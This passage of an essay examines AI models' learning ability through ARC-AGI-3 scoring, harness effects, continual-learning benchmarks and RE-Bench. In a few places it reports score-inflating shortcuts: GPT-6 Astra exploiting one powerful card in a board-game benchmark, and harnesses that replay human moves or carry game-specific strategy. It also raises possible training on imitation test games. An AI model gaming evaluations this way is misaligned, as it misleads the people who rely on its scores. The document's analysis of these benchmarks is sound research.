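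The designers tried to assume only Core Knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can block one another. They used no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and avoided conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game different from the others. To check this, they asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games probably had too much in common. This check uses the idea behind algorithmic complexity but does not require computing it.

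Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize keeps the rest hidden, using 55 to test commercial models and 55 for its competition. It designed the hidden games to be harder than the public ones and to work differently. ARC Prize counts only a player's first run at a game, because a second run would partly measure memory of the first.

To measure how well people do on the games, the foundation brought almost 500 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where they made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants earned at least $115, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the test only if at least two of them completed every level.

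Individual people often failed to solve the games, although ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 percent of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42 percent. Everyone who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 people finished bp35. The forum commenter momom2 calls the comparison between 100 percent for people and under 1 percent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measures to produce it. That charge is fair about the 100 percent figure, but the models' first scores were also far below a typical person's.

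### How ARC Prize scores a game

A program could win many games by trying everything, so the score depends on *action efficiency*, which is how few actions a test-taker needs in an unfamiliar game compared with people. An action is a move that affects the game, so reasoning doesn't count, however long it takes. For each level, ARC Prize's baseline is the median number of actions used by the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts.

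If *h* is the baseline and *a* is the number of actions the model used, the score for a level is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²).

A model that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1 percent. The equation in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a score of 132 percent, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115 percent as the maximum.

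Later levels count more. In a game with six levels, the weights are 1 to 6, which add up to 21. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first four levels, takes twice as many actions on the fifth and never completes the sixth. Its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 · 0.25) / 21 ≈ 54 percent.

The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model completed, which here is 15/21, or 71 percent. The overall result is the average across games. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline on a level, when the level could earn at most 4 percent.

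In April 2026, the foundation changed this method's baseline and raised the maximum score for a level. The baseline had been the second-best person's result on each level, which depended too much on luck. In at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution, and the player had no way to know it. The maximum had been 100 percent, so a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every other level could not make up for one weak level. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

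Even the new baseline is above the typical person's performance, because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. For the last level of the public game sp80, the baseline comes from the only 2 people out of 12 who reached and completed it. OpenAI later estimated from the game records that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public set.

### From under 1 percent to 100

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among the leading models, at 0.5 percent. Two newer models did no better in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their attempts and found that they often identified what a key did but not why it mattered. For example, Opus 4.7 identified that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan to rotate the container and then dip it.

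Prior knowledge also misled the models, much as it misled the people who walked a robot straight to a princess. GPT-5.5 treated one game about combining keys as a version of Breakout, the ball-and-paddle arcade game, and wasted moves on that theory. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects into place, but the model kept clicking.

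The results then improved quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

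These are scores on hidden games. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from OpenAI and is quoted in a comment in the forum thread *GPT-6 Astra*. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2, from November, has the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2 percent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's harness and maximum reasoning, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels and averaged 51.7 percent fewer actions per level. Once a leading model worked out the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person or better. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

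The model's notes suggest how it did this. It recorded the objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans in its own shorthand. In one game, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" listed two changes to make, in order, to mechanisms of different colours. When testers let it run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze. It added rules for combat and moving guards as it encountered them, and checked the program's predictions against what happened in the game.

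Using fewer actions doesn't translate directly into faster learning, because players need some actions to discover the rules and others to carry out a plan. Suppose a level takes 20 actions for someone who already knows the solution, 50 for the median person, and 24 for the model. The model used 52 percent fewer actions in total, but 87 percent fewer extra actions (4 versus 30). But the participants earned their bonus for finishing, not for using fewer actions. For a person, an extra key press is often easier than stopping to think, so some of their extra actions may reflect this choice rather than slower learning.

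Scores on the older tests predict these results poorly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, at 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 96.5 and 83.9 percent. On ARC-AGI-3, however, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44 percent. The page doesn't say which harness each model used, and a difference in harness could account for part of the gap. Even so, the two models look like a good example of premise 2, since they did about equally well on fixed puzzles but one coped far better with something new.

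### What the harness lets a model remember

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent with the same weights. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July how such a gap can arise. A reasoning model writes private text before each reply. The standard harness discarded this text after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. The model therefore had to interpret the game again on each turn, and in long games it lost the record of its early discoveries.

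OpenAI's harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. When the conversation becomes too long, the harness has the model summarise it instead of deleting the beginning, a method OpenAI calls *compaction*. On the public games, these two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the text it produced to about a sixth.

For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize tried both harnesses at several levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much the model writes to itself before it acts:

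| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's harness | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, OpenAI's harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
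| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With OpenAI's harness, reasoning effort made almost no difference. With the standard harness, the score rose from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. The most likely explanation is that much of the extra reasoning went into reconstructing what the model had already worked out. The low-scoring runs were also expensive, probably because a model that doesn't understand a game plays it for longer.

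Most of the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra remains when both models use the same harness. The score rose from about 30 to 99.9 percent with OpenAI's harness, and from 7.8 to 62.7 percent with the standard one. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, because only the first score was obtained with OpenAI's harness, but the headline overstates the harness's effect.

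ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same conditions, and because the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to manage with only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's harness seems fairer for a comparison with people, since the participants in San Francisco could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next. A person who forgot it each time would resemble D.C., the doctor with hippocampal damage, and would probably have scored badly despite intact intelligence. Companies also sell their models with this kind of memory, so the higher score describes the deployed agent that premise 3 is about.

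A harness can also contain knowledge of the games, and then the score doesn't measure only how well the model learns them. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game, but the score stayed at 0 on a different game. The harness had apparently supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, compare its predictions with the record of past moves, and plan with it. They reached 99 percent with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, without changing any weights. However, they used the public games, replayed those with low scores using a stronger model, and kept the better result. ARC Prize had already shown that a public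 score can mean little when it released a harness that gets 100 percent by replaying people's moves.

OpenAI's two settings contain no strategy for these games and are also used in ordinary conversations, so the effect of removing them provides evidence about learning. If GPT-6 Astra had known each game's rules from training, its score should have fallen only slightly when the harness discarded its reasoning. The score fell by 37 points, so much of the model's success depended on what it had worked out while playing. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model that knows a game's rules can still lose track of a half-finished plan.

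### Similar games, cost and open-ended work

The strongest reason to doubt these results is that the models may have practiced on similar games. Developers couldn't train on the hidden games without a leak, but they could generate thousands of imitations. The ARC-AGI-3 paper warned against this and said that official scores should come from models without special preparation, but outsiders can't check whether they do. The hidden games deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes imitations less useful, but general practice at exploring small games could still help.

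If the models had practised on similar games, that practice would count towards their priors, and they would be less efficient than models that took the same number of actions without it. The same applies to people who have played video games for years. Dubey and colleagues showed how much players depend on such background knowledge. To distinguish learning ability from the effects of long practice at this kind of learning, researchers would have to train models with and without similar games and compare their results on the hidden set.

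The models were also much more expensive than people. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while participants cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses. This difference matters to anyone deciding whom to employ, but it doesn't show that the model learned inefficiently in Chollet's sense, because his formula counts information, not computing power. High cost isn't inevitable. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor with no internet access and scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. The system tested guesses with short series of moves, and kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the guesses it had rejected and programs it could reuse. It did not train any weights on the test games. However, Frieder had prepared the system for the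 competition, so its score is weaker evidence of how a general-purpose model would do.

The games are also simpler than most work. ARC Prize acknowledges that they are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and that each has a definite end. A scientist who repeats an experiment may get a different answer because the equipment was faulty or the sample was too small. It may therefore take fifty observations to settle a question in a laboratory, while one clear observation can settle how a key works in a game. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency on the games doesn't show how well it would handle that kind of uncertainty.

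Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, raises a related doubt in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. Marcus calls the model impressive and feels vindicated that it builds symbolic models of the games, an approach he has advocated for years. But he thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects the model to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He describes his view as very tentative. At the end of 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet on ten tasks for AI, including learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to that task, but its games are far smaller than commercial ones.

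There is some evidence from larger games, such as a demonstration cited by OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so training data about the original may have covered much of what the model needed. A better test of robustness would change a rule halfway through a game, or make some moves fail at random, and measure how many actions people and models need to recover.

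Even given these objections, premise 3 is false as a claim about learning within a single task. The best models start an unfamiliar game without its rules, work them out from a limited number of moves, and use them on harder levels, often with fewer actions than people who completed the same levels. Premise 2 also needs an exception, because a frozen model's score on this kind of benchmark depends on how efficiently it learns. It is less certain how long such learning can continue. People who finished a game typically took about eight minutes, while a research project can last for years. A model on such a project would have to summarise its own summaries many times, and might lose an odd measurement from the first month that seemed unimportant then but mattered later.

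## Learning from one task to the next: continual learning

*Continual learning* is improving through a sequence of experiences and keeping that improvement from one task to the next. The best models learn well within a single task, so premise 3 now depends on how much of that learning they retain when the next task begins.

### Context, notes and weights

A deployed model can keep experience in its context window, in saved notes, or in its weights. Suppose a model answers questions about a company's sales database, and on Monday it finds that the electronics department records prices in cents. If Tuesday's questions continue the same conversation, that finding is still in the context window, along with the failed query that led to it. The harness could instead save a note about the prices and show it to the model on Tuesday. Or the company could train the model on Monday's work, adjusting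 its weights until it treats those prices as cents without a reminder.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of professional work, describes all of these with one equation:

(new weights, new notes) = U(old weights, old notes, experience).

U is the update procedure, and "notes" means everything the harness keeps, such as saved conversations, written lessons and reusable programs. In a frozen model the new weights equal the old ones, so any lasting learning has to be in the notes.

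The context window preserves details exactly, but it fills up. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Notes can last indefinitely, and people can read and correct them, but the model has to choose what to write down before it is clear what will matter. The harness also has to retrieve the right note at the right time. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found that, over 12 rounds of code repair, the same stored skill could improve or harm overall performance depending only on which tasks the harness retrieved it for. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that models can also spoil useful notes by continually rewriting them.

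Weights take up no room in the context window and can hold skills that are hard to put into words. But training a model on something new can damage what it learned before.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

In *catastrophic forgetting*, a network loses old skills because training on a new task overwrites the weights those skills depended on. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They taught a small network sums involving the number 1, then sums involving the number 2, and it quickly forgot how to do the first set.

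An even smaller network shows why this happens. Suppose it predicts *w*₁ · *x*₁ + *w*₂ · *x*₂. In task A, the input (1, 1) should give 2, and the network has solved this with both weights at 1. In task B, the input (1, 0) should give 3. If we train on B alone, gradient descent raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged, because the second input is always 0. The network gets B right, but its answer to A is now 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but training on B alone doesn't find them. Gradient descent does find them if we mix in old examples of A, a method called *replay*. Other methods penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or freeze the network and train a small number of added weights.

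*Loss of plasticity* is a different problem, in which the network becomes worse at learning anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. Some of its units had stopped responding to any input. Resetting a few little-used units at a time preserved the network's ability to learn. Forgetting reduces a network's accumulated skill, while loss of plasticity reduces its skill-acquisition efficiency. These networks were tiny by current standards and had no pretraining, so a large language model may not deteriorate at the same rate.

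More recent methods try to update a language model without disturbing much of what it already knows. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested how well it still answered general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 percent after ordinary training, by 71 percent when they trained only a small set of added weights, and by 11 percent when they changed only the memory slots that the new facts used unusually heavily. The model learned the new facts equally well with all three methods.

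*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses in-context learning to change a model's weights. A copy of the model that has a worked example in its context window acts as the teacher. The model itself gets only the problem, and training moves its answers towards the teacher's. The model thus learns to do without the example what it could previously do only with it. Because it trains on its own answers, its behaviour changes less and it forgets less. Researchers have also built services that do such training during deployment, storing records of an agent's work and repeatedly training on them while the agent keeps working.

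A model that can repeat a new fact may still be unable to use it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests whether a system can combine new facts with what it already knew, drop outdated beliefs, and recognise what it doesn't know. For instance, a model that learns that prices are in cents should doubt the average price it calculated last week.

### Does a worker have to learn on the job?

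In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel argued that the lack of continual learning is a huge obstacle to using language models as employees. He thinks people are useful more because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise than because of their raw intelligence. A model may start out better than a new employee, but it doesn't improve over the next six months as the employee does.

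Patel compared teaching a model through written instructions to teaching the saxophone without letting anyone practise. A student tries to play a piece, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries the same piece. This won't work, however good the notes are, because much of the skill can't be written down.

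Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he argued that language models learn what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen as a result of their own actions. In ordinary use, a model has no goal against which it could judge the effects of its replies, so it can't tell which were right or learn from them. Sutton thinks that an intelligent system should learn from the results of its actions throughout its life, as animals do, with no separate training phase. Patel was not fully persuaded, and suggested that imitating people could supply the knowledge that makes learning from experience possible.

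The usual reply is that long contexts, notes and frequent retraining can substitute for continual learning. Fifty hours of reading covers much of what a new employee learns in the first weeks, such as who is responsible for what and how the company formats its reports. Much office knowledge is also easier to write down than how to play the saxophone. Sutton's objection is weaker where the work provides feedback. For example, failed tests show a model that its program is wrong. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, models predicted the results of their moves and corrected their theories.

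Retraining is a less complete substitute. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a developer can add new skills every couple of months. But the developer needs a record of the work and permission to train on it, and by default the leading companies don't train on business customers' conversations. They also have good reason to keep one company's database out of weights that its competitors use. Retraining is better suited to skills that many customers need than to what a model would learn by working in one laboratory.

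### A benchmark for lasting learning

Researchers can measure how well notes and long contexts substitute for learning on the job. A series of ordinary test problems is poorly suited to this, because solving the first problem in a mathematics contest does little to help with the second. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared such series with ones designed so that later tasks could reuse parts of earlier solutions, evidence or procedures. Good memory designs were hard to distinguish from bad ones on the ordinary series, but the differences were clearer on the designed series. Without reusable material the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agents worse. A model may therefore show no learning on a test because the earlier tasks contained nothing useful for the later ones.

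Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built six sequences in which the tasks share a hidden structure that a model can't know from its training:

| Domain | Tasks in the sequence | What earlier tasks can teach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing bugs | 19 | How two software projects are organised |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones |
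| Predicting survival from a fictional disease | 20 | Which traits matter across five differently recorded studies |
| Querying a database | 40 | What the tables and columns mean |
| Playing poker | 120 | How each type of opponent bets |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How prices, products and cities affect demand |

Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help. Each sequence also had to leave plenty of room for improvement and provide information a system could learn from.

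In the database sequence, the agent answers questions about Amazon products and reviews. The column names are abbreviations such as "vrf" for a verified purchase, and electronics prices are in cents while other departments use dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and for a correct answer its reward is

1 − (queries used / 15).

A wrong answer earns 0. An agent that already knows where to find verified purchases might need one query and earn 0.93, while one that has to rediscover the layout might need three and earn 0.80.

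After question 20 the database changes. Electronics products get a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays, so an agent that keeps using it gets a plausible but outdated answer instead of an error message. Musical instruments get a new table of product attributes, and the old table remains under another name with some rows missing. In the Snorkel AI talk transcript *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa explains that the agent is told about the migration and about its wrong answers. It still has to work out which of its old knowledge remains valid.

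### Gain and normalized gain

A high reward in these sequences could mean that a system learned a lot or that it was good at the work from the start. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system in two ways. The *stateful* system carries its experience forward, while the *stateless* one starts every task afresh. The *gain* on task *t* is

*g*_t = *r*_t(stateful) − *r*_t(stateless).

In the verified-purchases example, the difference is 0.93 − 0.80 = 0.13. Subtracting the stateless reward on the same task removes the effect of how hard that task is and how capable the system already was.

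Strong systems have less room for gain, so the researchers also divide by the room available. If *r*_max is the highest possible average reward, then

normalized gain = (average stateful reward − average stateless reward) / (*r*_max − average stateless reward).

Suppose the maximum is 1. Experience raises a weak model's reward from 0.20 to 0.40, and a strong model's from 0.60 to 0.64.

Weak model: (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25

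Strong model: (0.64 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.10

The weak model achieved a quarter of the improvement available to it, and the strong one a tenth. By this measure the weak model is the better learner, but an employer would still choose the strong one for this work. Asawa and colleagues therefore report reward and cost as well as gain. Dividing the gain by the available improvement can also mislead, since the last part of that improvement is often the hardest to achieve.

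Gain is the difference between two scores, so chance variation in either score affects it. The researchers averaged five stateful runs of nearly every system but ran the stateless version only once. In their detailed results, the margin of error for each gain is identical to the margin for the stateful reward, so it leaves out chance variation in the stateless score. Small differences in gain between systems are therefore less reliable than the published margins indicate.

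### Why the simplest memory did best

The simplest way to carry experience from one task to the next is to leave the whole history in the context window. Asawa and colleagues compared this approach with Claude Code and with several memory systems. *Notepad* has the model keep its own notes, *Mem0* extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and *ACE* updates a written playbook after every task.

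| Memory | Model | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Whole history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
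| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Plain in-context learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, and most of the dedicated memory systems did worse than the same model with its full history. Mem0, an exception, matched plain context here and is slightly ahead of it on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, at 22.4 percent to 18.9 percent. Claude Code is tied for first on that leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.7, generally the more capable model, gained less than Sonnet 4.6, which fits premise 2, though the margins of error overlap.

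The notepad hurt performance most in poker. Over 120 hands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) when it started every hand afresh, 340 with its full history in view, and only 115 with the notepad. The opponent changed four times, so the model may have applied its notes about one opponent to another.

Asawa and colleagues describe two typical failures. One is overreacting to the latest result. In the sales sequence, an agent decided that it had predicted too many sales of a bed frame in New York, so it forecast no growth for five years. After the next score, it concluded that this was too low and forecast growth of about 16 percent a year. It made this change without consulting what it already knew about long-run demand.

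The other is ignoring earlier evidence that still applies. By the 15th task of the disease sequence, an agent had seen data from several earlier studies that recorded family history, education and a blood protein. The current study recorded none of the three, and the task was to use the earlier studies to estimate survival for patient groups defined by them. The agent decided that these groups belonged to some other study and gave all 28 the same survival estimates.

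In the talk, Asawa suggested that elaborate memory may make an agent too confident in what it has already written down. A note may preserve only a conclusion, while the full history lets the model reinterpret the observations behind it. But these sequences are short enough for most of the history to fit in the context window, which favours the simplest method. *SCLATE* (2026), a system for running such comparisons over simulated days or weeks, reports that no single memory system is best for every model and that adding one does not reliably improve on the memory already built into the harness.

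### Newer models

The leaderboard lists no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, so it has no results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The best evidence on later models comes from other tests, one of which resembles research more closely than most tests do.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic or finding the equation behind noisy data. The agents had 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files, while another started afresh each time. The researchers scored final solutions from 0 to 100. To reward speed, they also averaged the best score so far over the 30 minutes. Suppose both copies end at 80 points, but one finds its solution after 5 minutes and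 the other after 15. Their averages are 80 · 25/30 ≈ 67 and 80 · 15/30 = 40.

| Model | Final score, starting afresh | Change in final score with experience | Change in speed measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |

Experience helped every agent find good solutions sooner, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better ones. The experienced copies led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 at the deadline. The losses for the two strongest models were only slightly larger than the variation Qin and colleagues saw when they repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was up to 0.75 points. These models may also have had little left to gain, because half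 an hour was enough for them to do about as well without experience as with it.

The benefit came almost entirely from the start of each problem. Kimi K3 produced its first working solution 9 minutes sooner with experience. When the researchers began counting at each copy's first working solution and measured only the gain over that solution's score, the advantage disappeared for all five agents. The agents had learned to reach a working solution sooner, perhaps by reusing old code, but had not become better at improving it.

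Qin and colleagues also tried passing on only written lessons, each with its supporting evidence and the conditions under which it applied. Some agents got lessons from earlier problems in the same series, others got lessons from an unrelated series, and the rest got none. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and unrelated lessons improved the final result by similar amounts. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from general advice about running experiments, although this comparison used only one series of problems.

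Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that three leading models showed no improvement over up to 30 playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers, each of which would take a person two to four hours. Newer models started with higher scores but did not learn faster. The models kept making the same tactical mistakes, and they tried few of the 32 broad types of card deck even though most playthroughs did not count towards their score.

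Epoch AI then measured learning more directly by comparing agents that had ten playthroughs with agents that had two. At first, the extra practice made no detectable difference or lowered the score. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 5 more of the 21 objectives with the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models achieved 2 to 3 more. Epoch AI also observed that more capable models took better notes. It had also tried 18 playthroughs, which helped little more than ten.

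GPT-6 Astra's result shows why a gain is more informative than a score. It did far better than earlier models by exploiting a single powerful card, which the best human player had also used and which Epoch AI has since banned. Its score alone doesn't show whether it discovered the trick through practice or saw it immediately. An outside audit found that the agents in the July tests filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. It also argued that the set-up made learning harder than necessary, so the results may understate what the models can do.

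*Continual Learning Exam* is harder to interpret. It has 120 tasks with five linked assignments each, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 47.7 percent of the 600 assignments. The published "gain", a median of 5.3 percentage points, comes from giving agents feedback and a second attempt at an assignment they have failed. The exam had no stateless comparison, so the low completion rate may reflect the difficulty of the work as much as a failure to learn. Treating this gain and Asawa's as the same quantity because they share a name would be a jingle fallacy.

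### What gain can't show

Researchers can't compare gain directly between people and models, because a person, unlike a model, can't be reset before every task. For its 13 human players, Epoch AI subtracted the score in the first two playthroughs from the score in the last two. It acknowledges that this may inflate the estimate of human learning, because people knew that their early attempts didn't count and may have used them to explore.

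A gain also doesn't show whether the system learned something it can use on other tasks. An agent that memorises the columns of one database can have a high gain but be no better prepared for another database, whereas a researcher who learns to distrust a certain kind of measurement can use that lesson for years. To detect this difference, a benchmark would have to test whether experience in one field helps a system learn another faster.

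The sequences are also short. Those in Continual Learning Bench have 12 to 120 tasks, while people go through hundreds or thousands. *ContinualSkillBench* links 100 tasks in each of five domains and finds that working through them in order generally helps, though how much varies widely between models. *MetaClaw* (2026) includes a test of 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. Even that is only about two months of work, and a simulated day can pass in minutes.

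Over longer periods, a model would have to rely increasingly on summaries. Suppose an agent reads and writes 500,000 tokens a day. It fills a million-token context window in two days and processes 125 million tokens in a year of 250 working days, so less than 1 percent of the year's record fits in the window. If the harness summarises the conversation 50 times and each summary has a 95 percent chance of preserving an important detail, the chance that the detail survives all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. Saving the detail in a file protects it, but only if the agent identifies it as important before it is lost and later searches for it.

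Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that updates its weights as it works. Asawa expects another year or two of easy improvements from better context and notes, but believes learning through weight updates will matter more in the long run. He would even train new models from scratch, with an early phase that teaches them how to learn.

Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that a deployed model keeps nothing useful from its work. The newer models start related problems sooner, and some have begun to improve with practice on the board game. The premise is more accurate about the quality of finished research, since experience made almost no difference to the best agents' final solutions in the test by Qin and colleagues. But that test gave agents only a few half-hour problems to learn from, much less experience than a doctoral student has.

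At the current pace of releases, a year-long research project will continue after the model that began it has been replaced. The new model can read the old model's notes, but it can't simply take over training stored in the old model's weights. Developers would have to repeat that training on the new model, so they have a practical reason to keep improving notes even if weights turn out to be the better place to store experience.

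## Does learning ability predict research capability better than skill does?

Premise 4 is that research requires skills the researcher lacks at the start. Suppose a company hires someone to make its language models train faster. A good education covers the mathematics and programming, but not the bug that silently drops the last batch of data or the obvious improvement that a colleague tried and abandoned. The new employee can find the bug by reading the code, but has to ask about the failed attempt because nobody published it. Developing a sense of which experiments are worth running takes even longer, since it usually comes from running many and seeing the results.

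A test of learning should predict research output better than a test of skill if research consists mostly of acquiring such knowledge, and worse if it consists mostly of applying what one already knows. Nobody seems to have compared the two predictors for AI models. The available evidence concerns how the performance of people and models changes as they spend longer on a task, how much an insider's knowledge helps, and the research that models have already done.

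### Performance against time

In 2024 Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks. One was to make a training script run faster without changing its results. The researchers collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and compared them with attempts by AI agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high.

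This may not show that people learned on the job and models didn't, because scores can rise with time for other reasons. People need time to read the instructions and write the code, so a low score after two hours may only mean that the work is unfinished. The researchers also got the 32-hour human scores by taking the best of several eight-hour attempts, usually by different people, so nobody worked for 32 hours. Similarly, they divided the agents' longer time budgets into separate short runs and kept the best result.

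Repeated attempts raise the best score without any learning. If an agent succeeds in 20 percent of its half-hour runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 97 percent.

To isolate learning, we would compare an agent's results from one continuous eight-hour run with its results from 16 fresh half-hour runs. The agents of 2024 did better with the fresh runs, so building on their earlier work helped them less than starting over.

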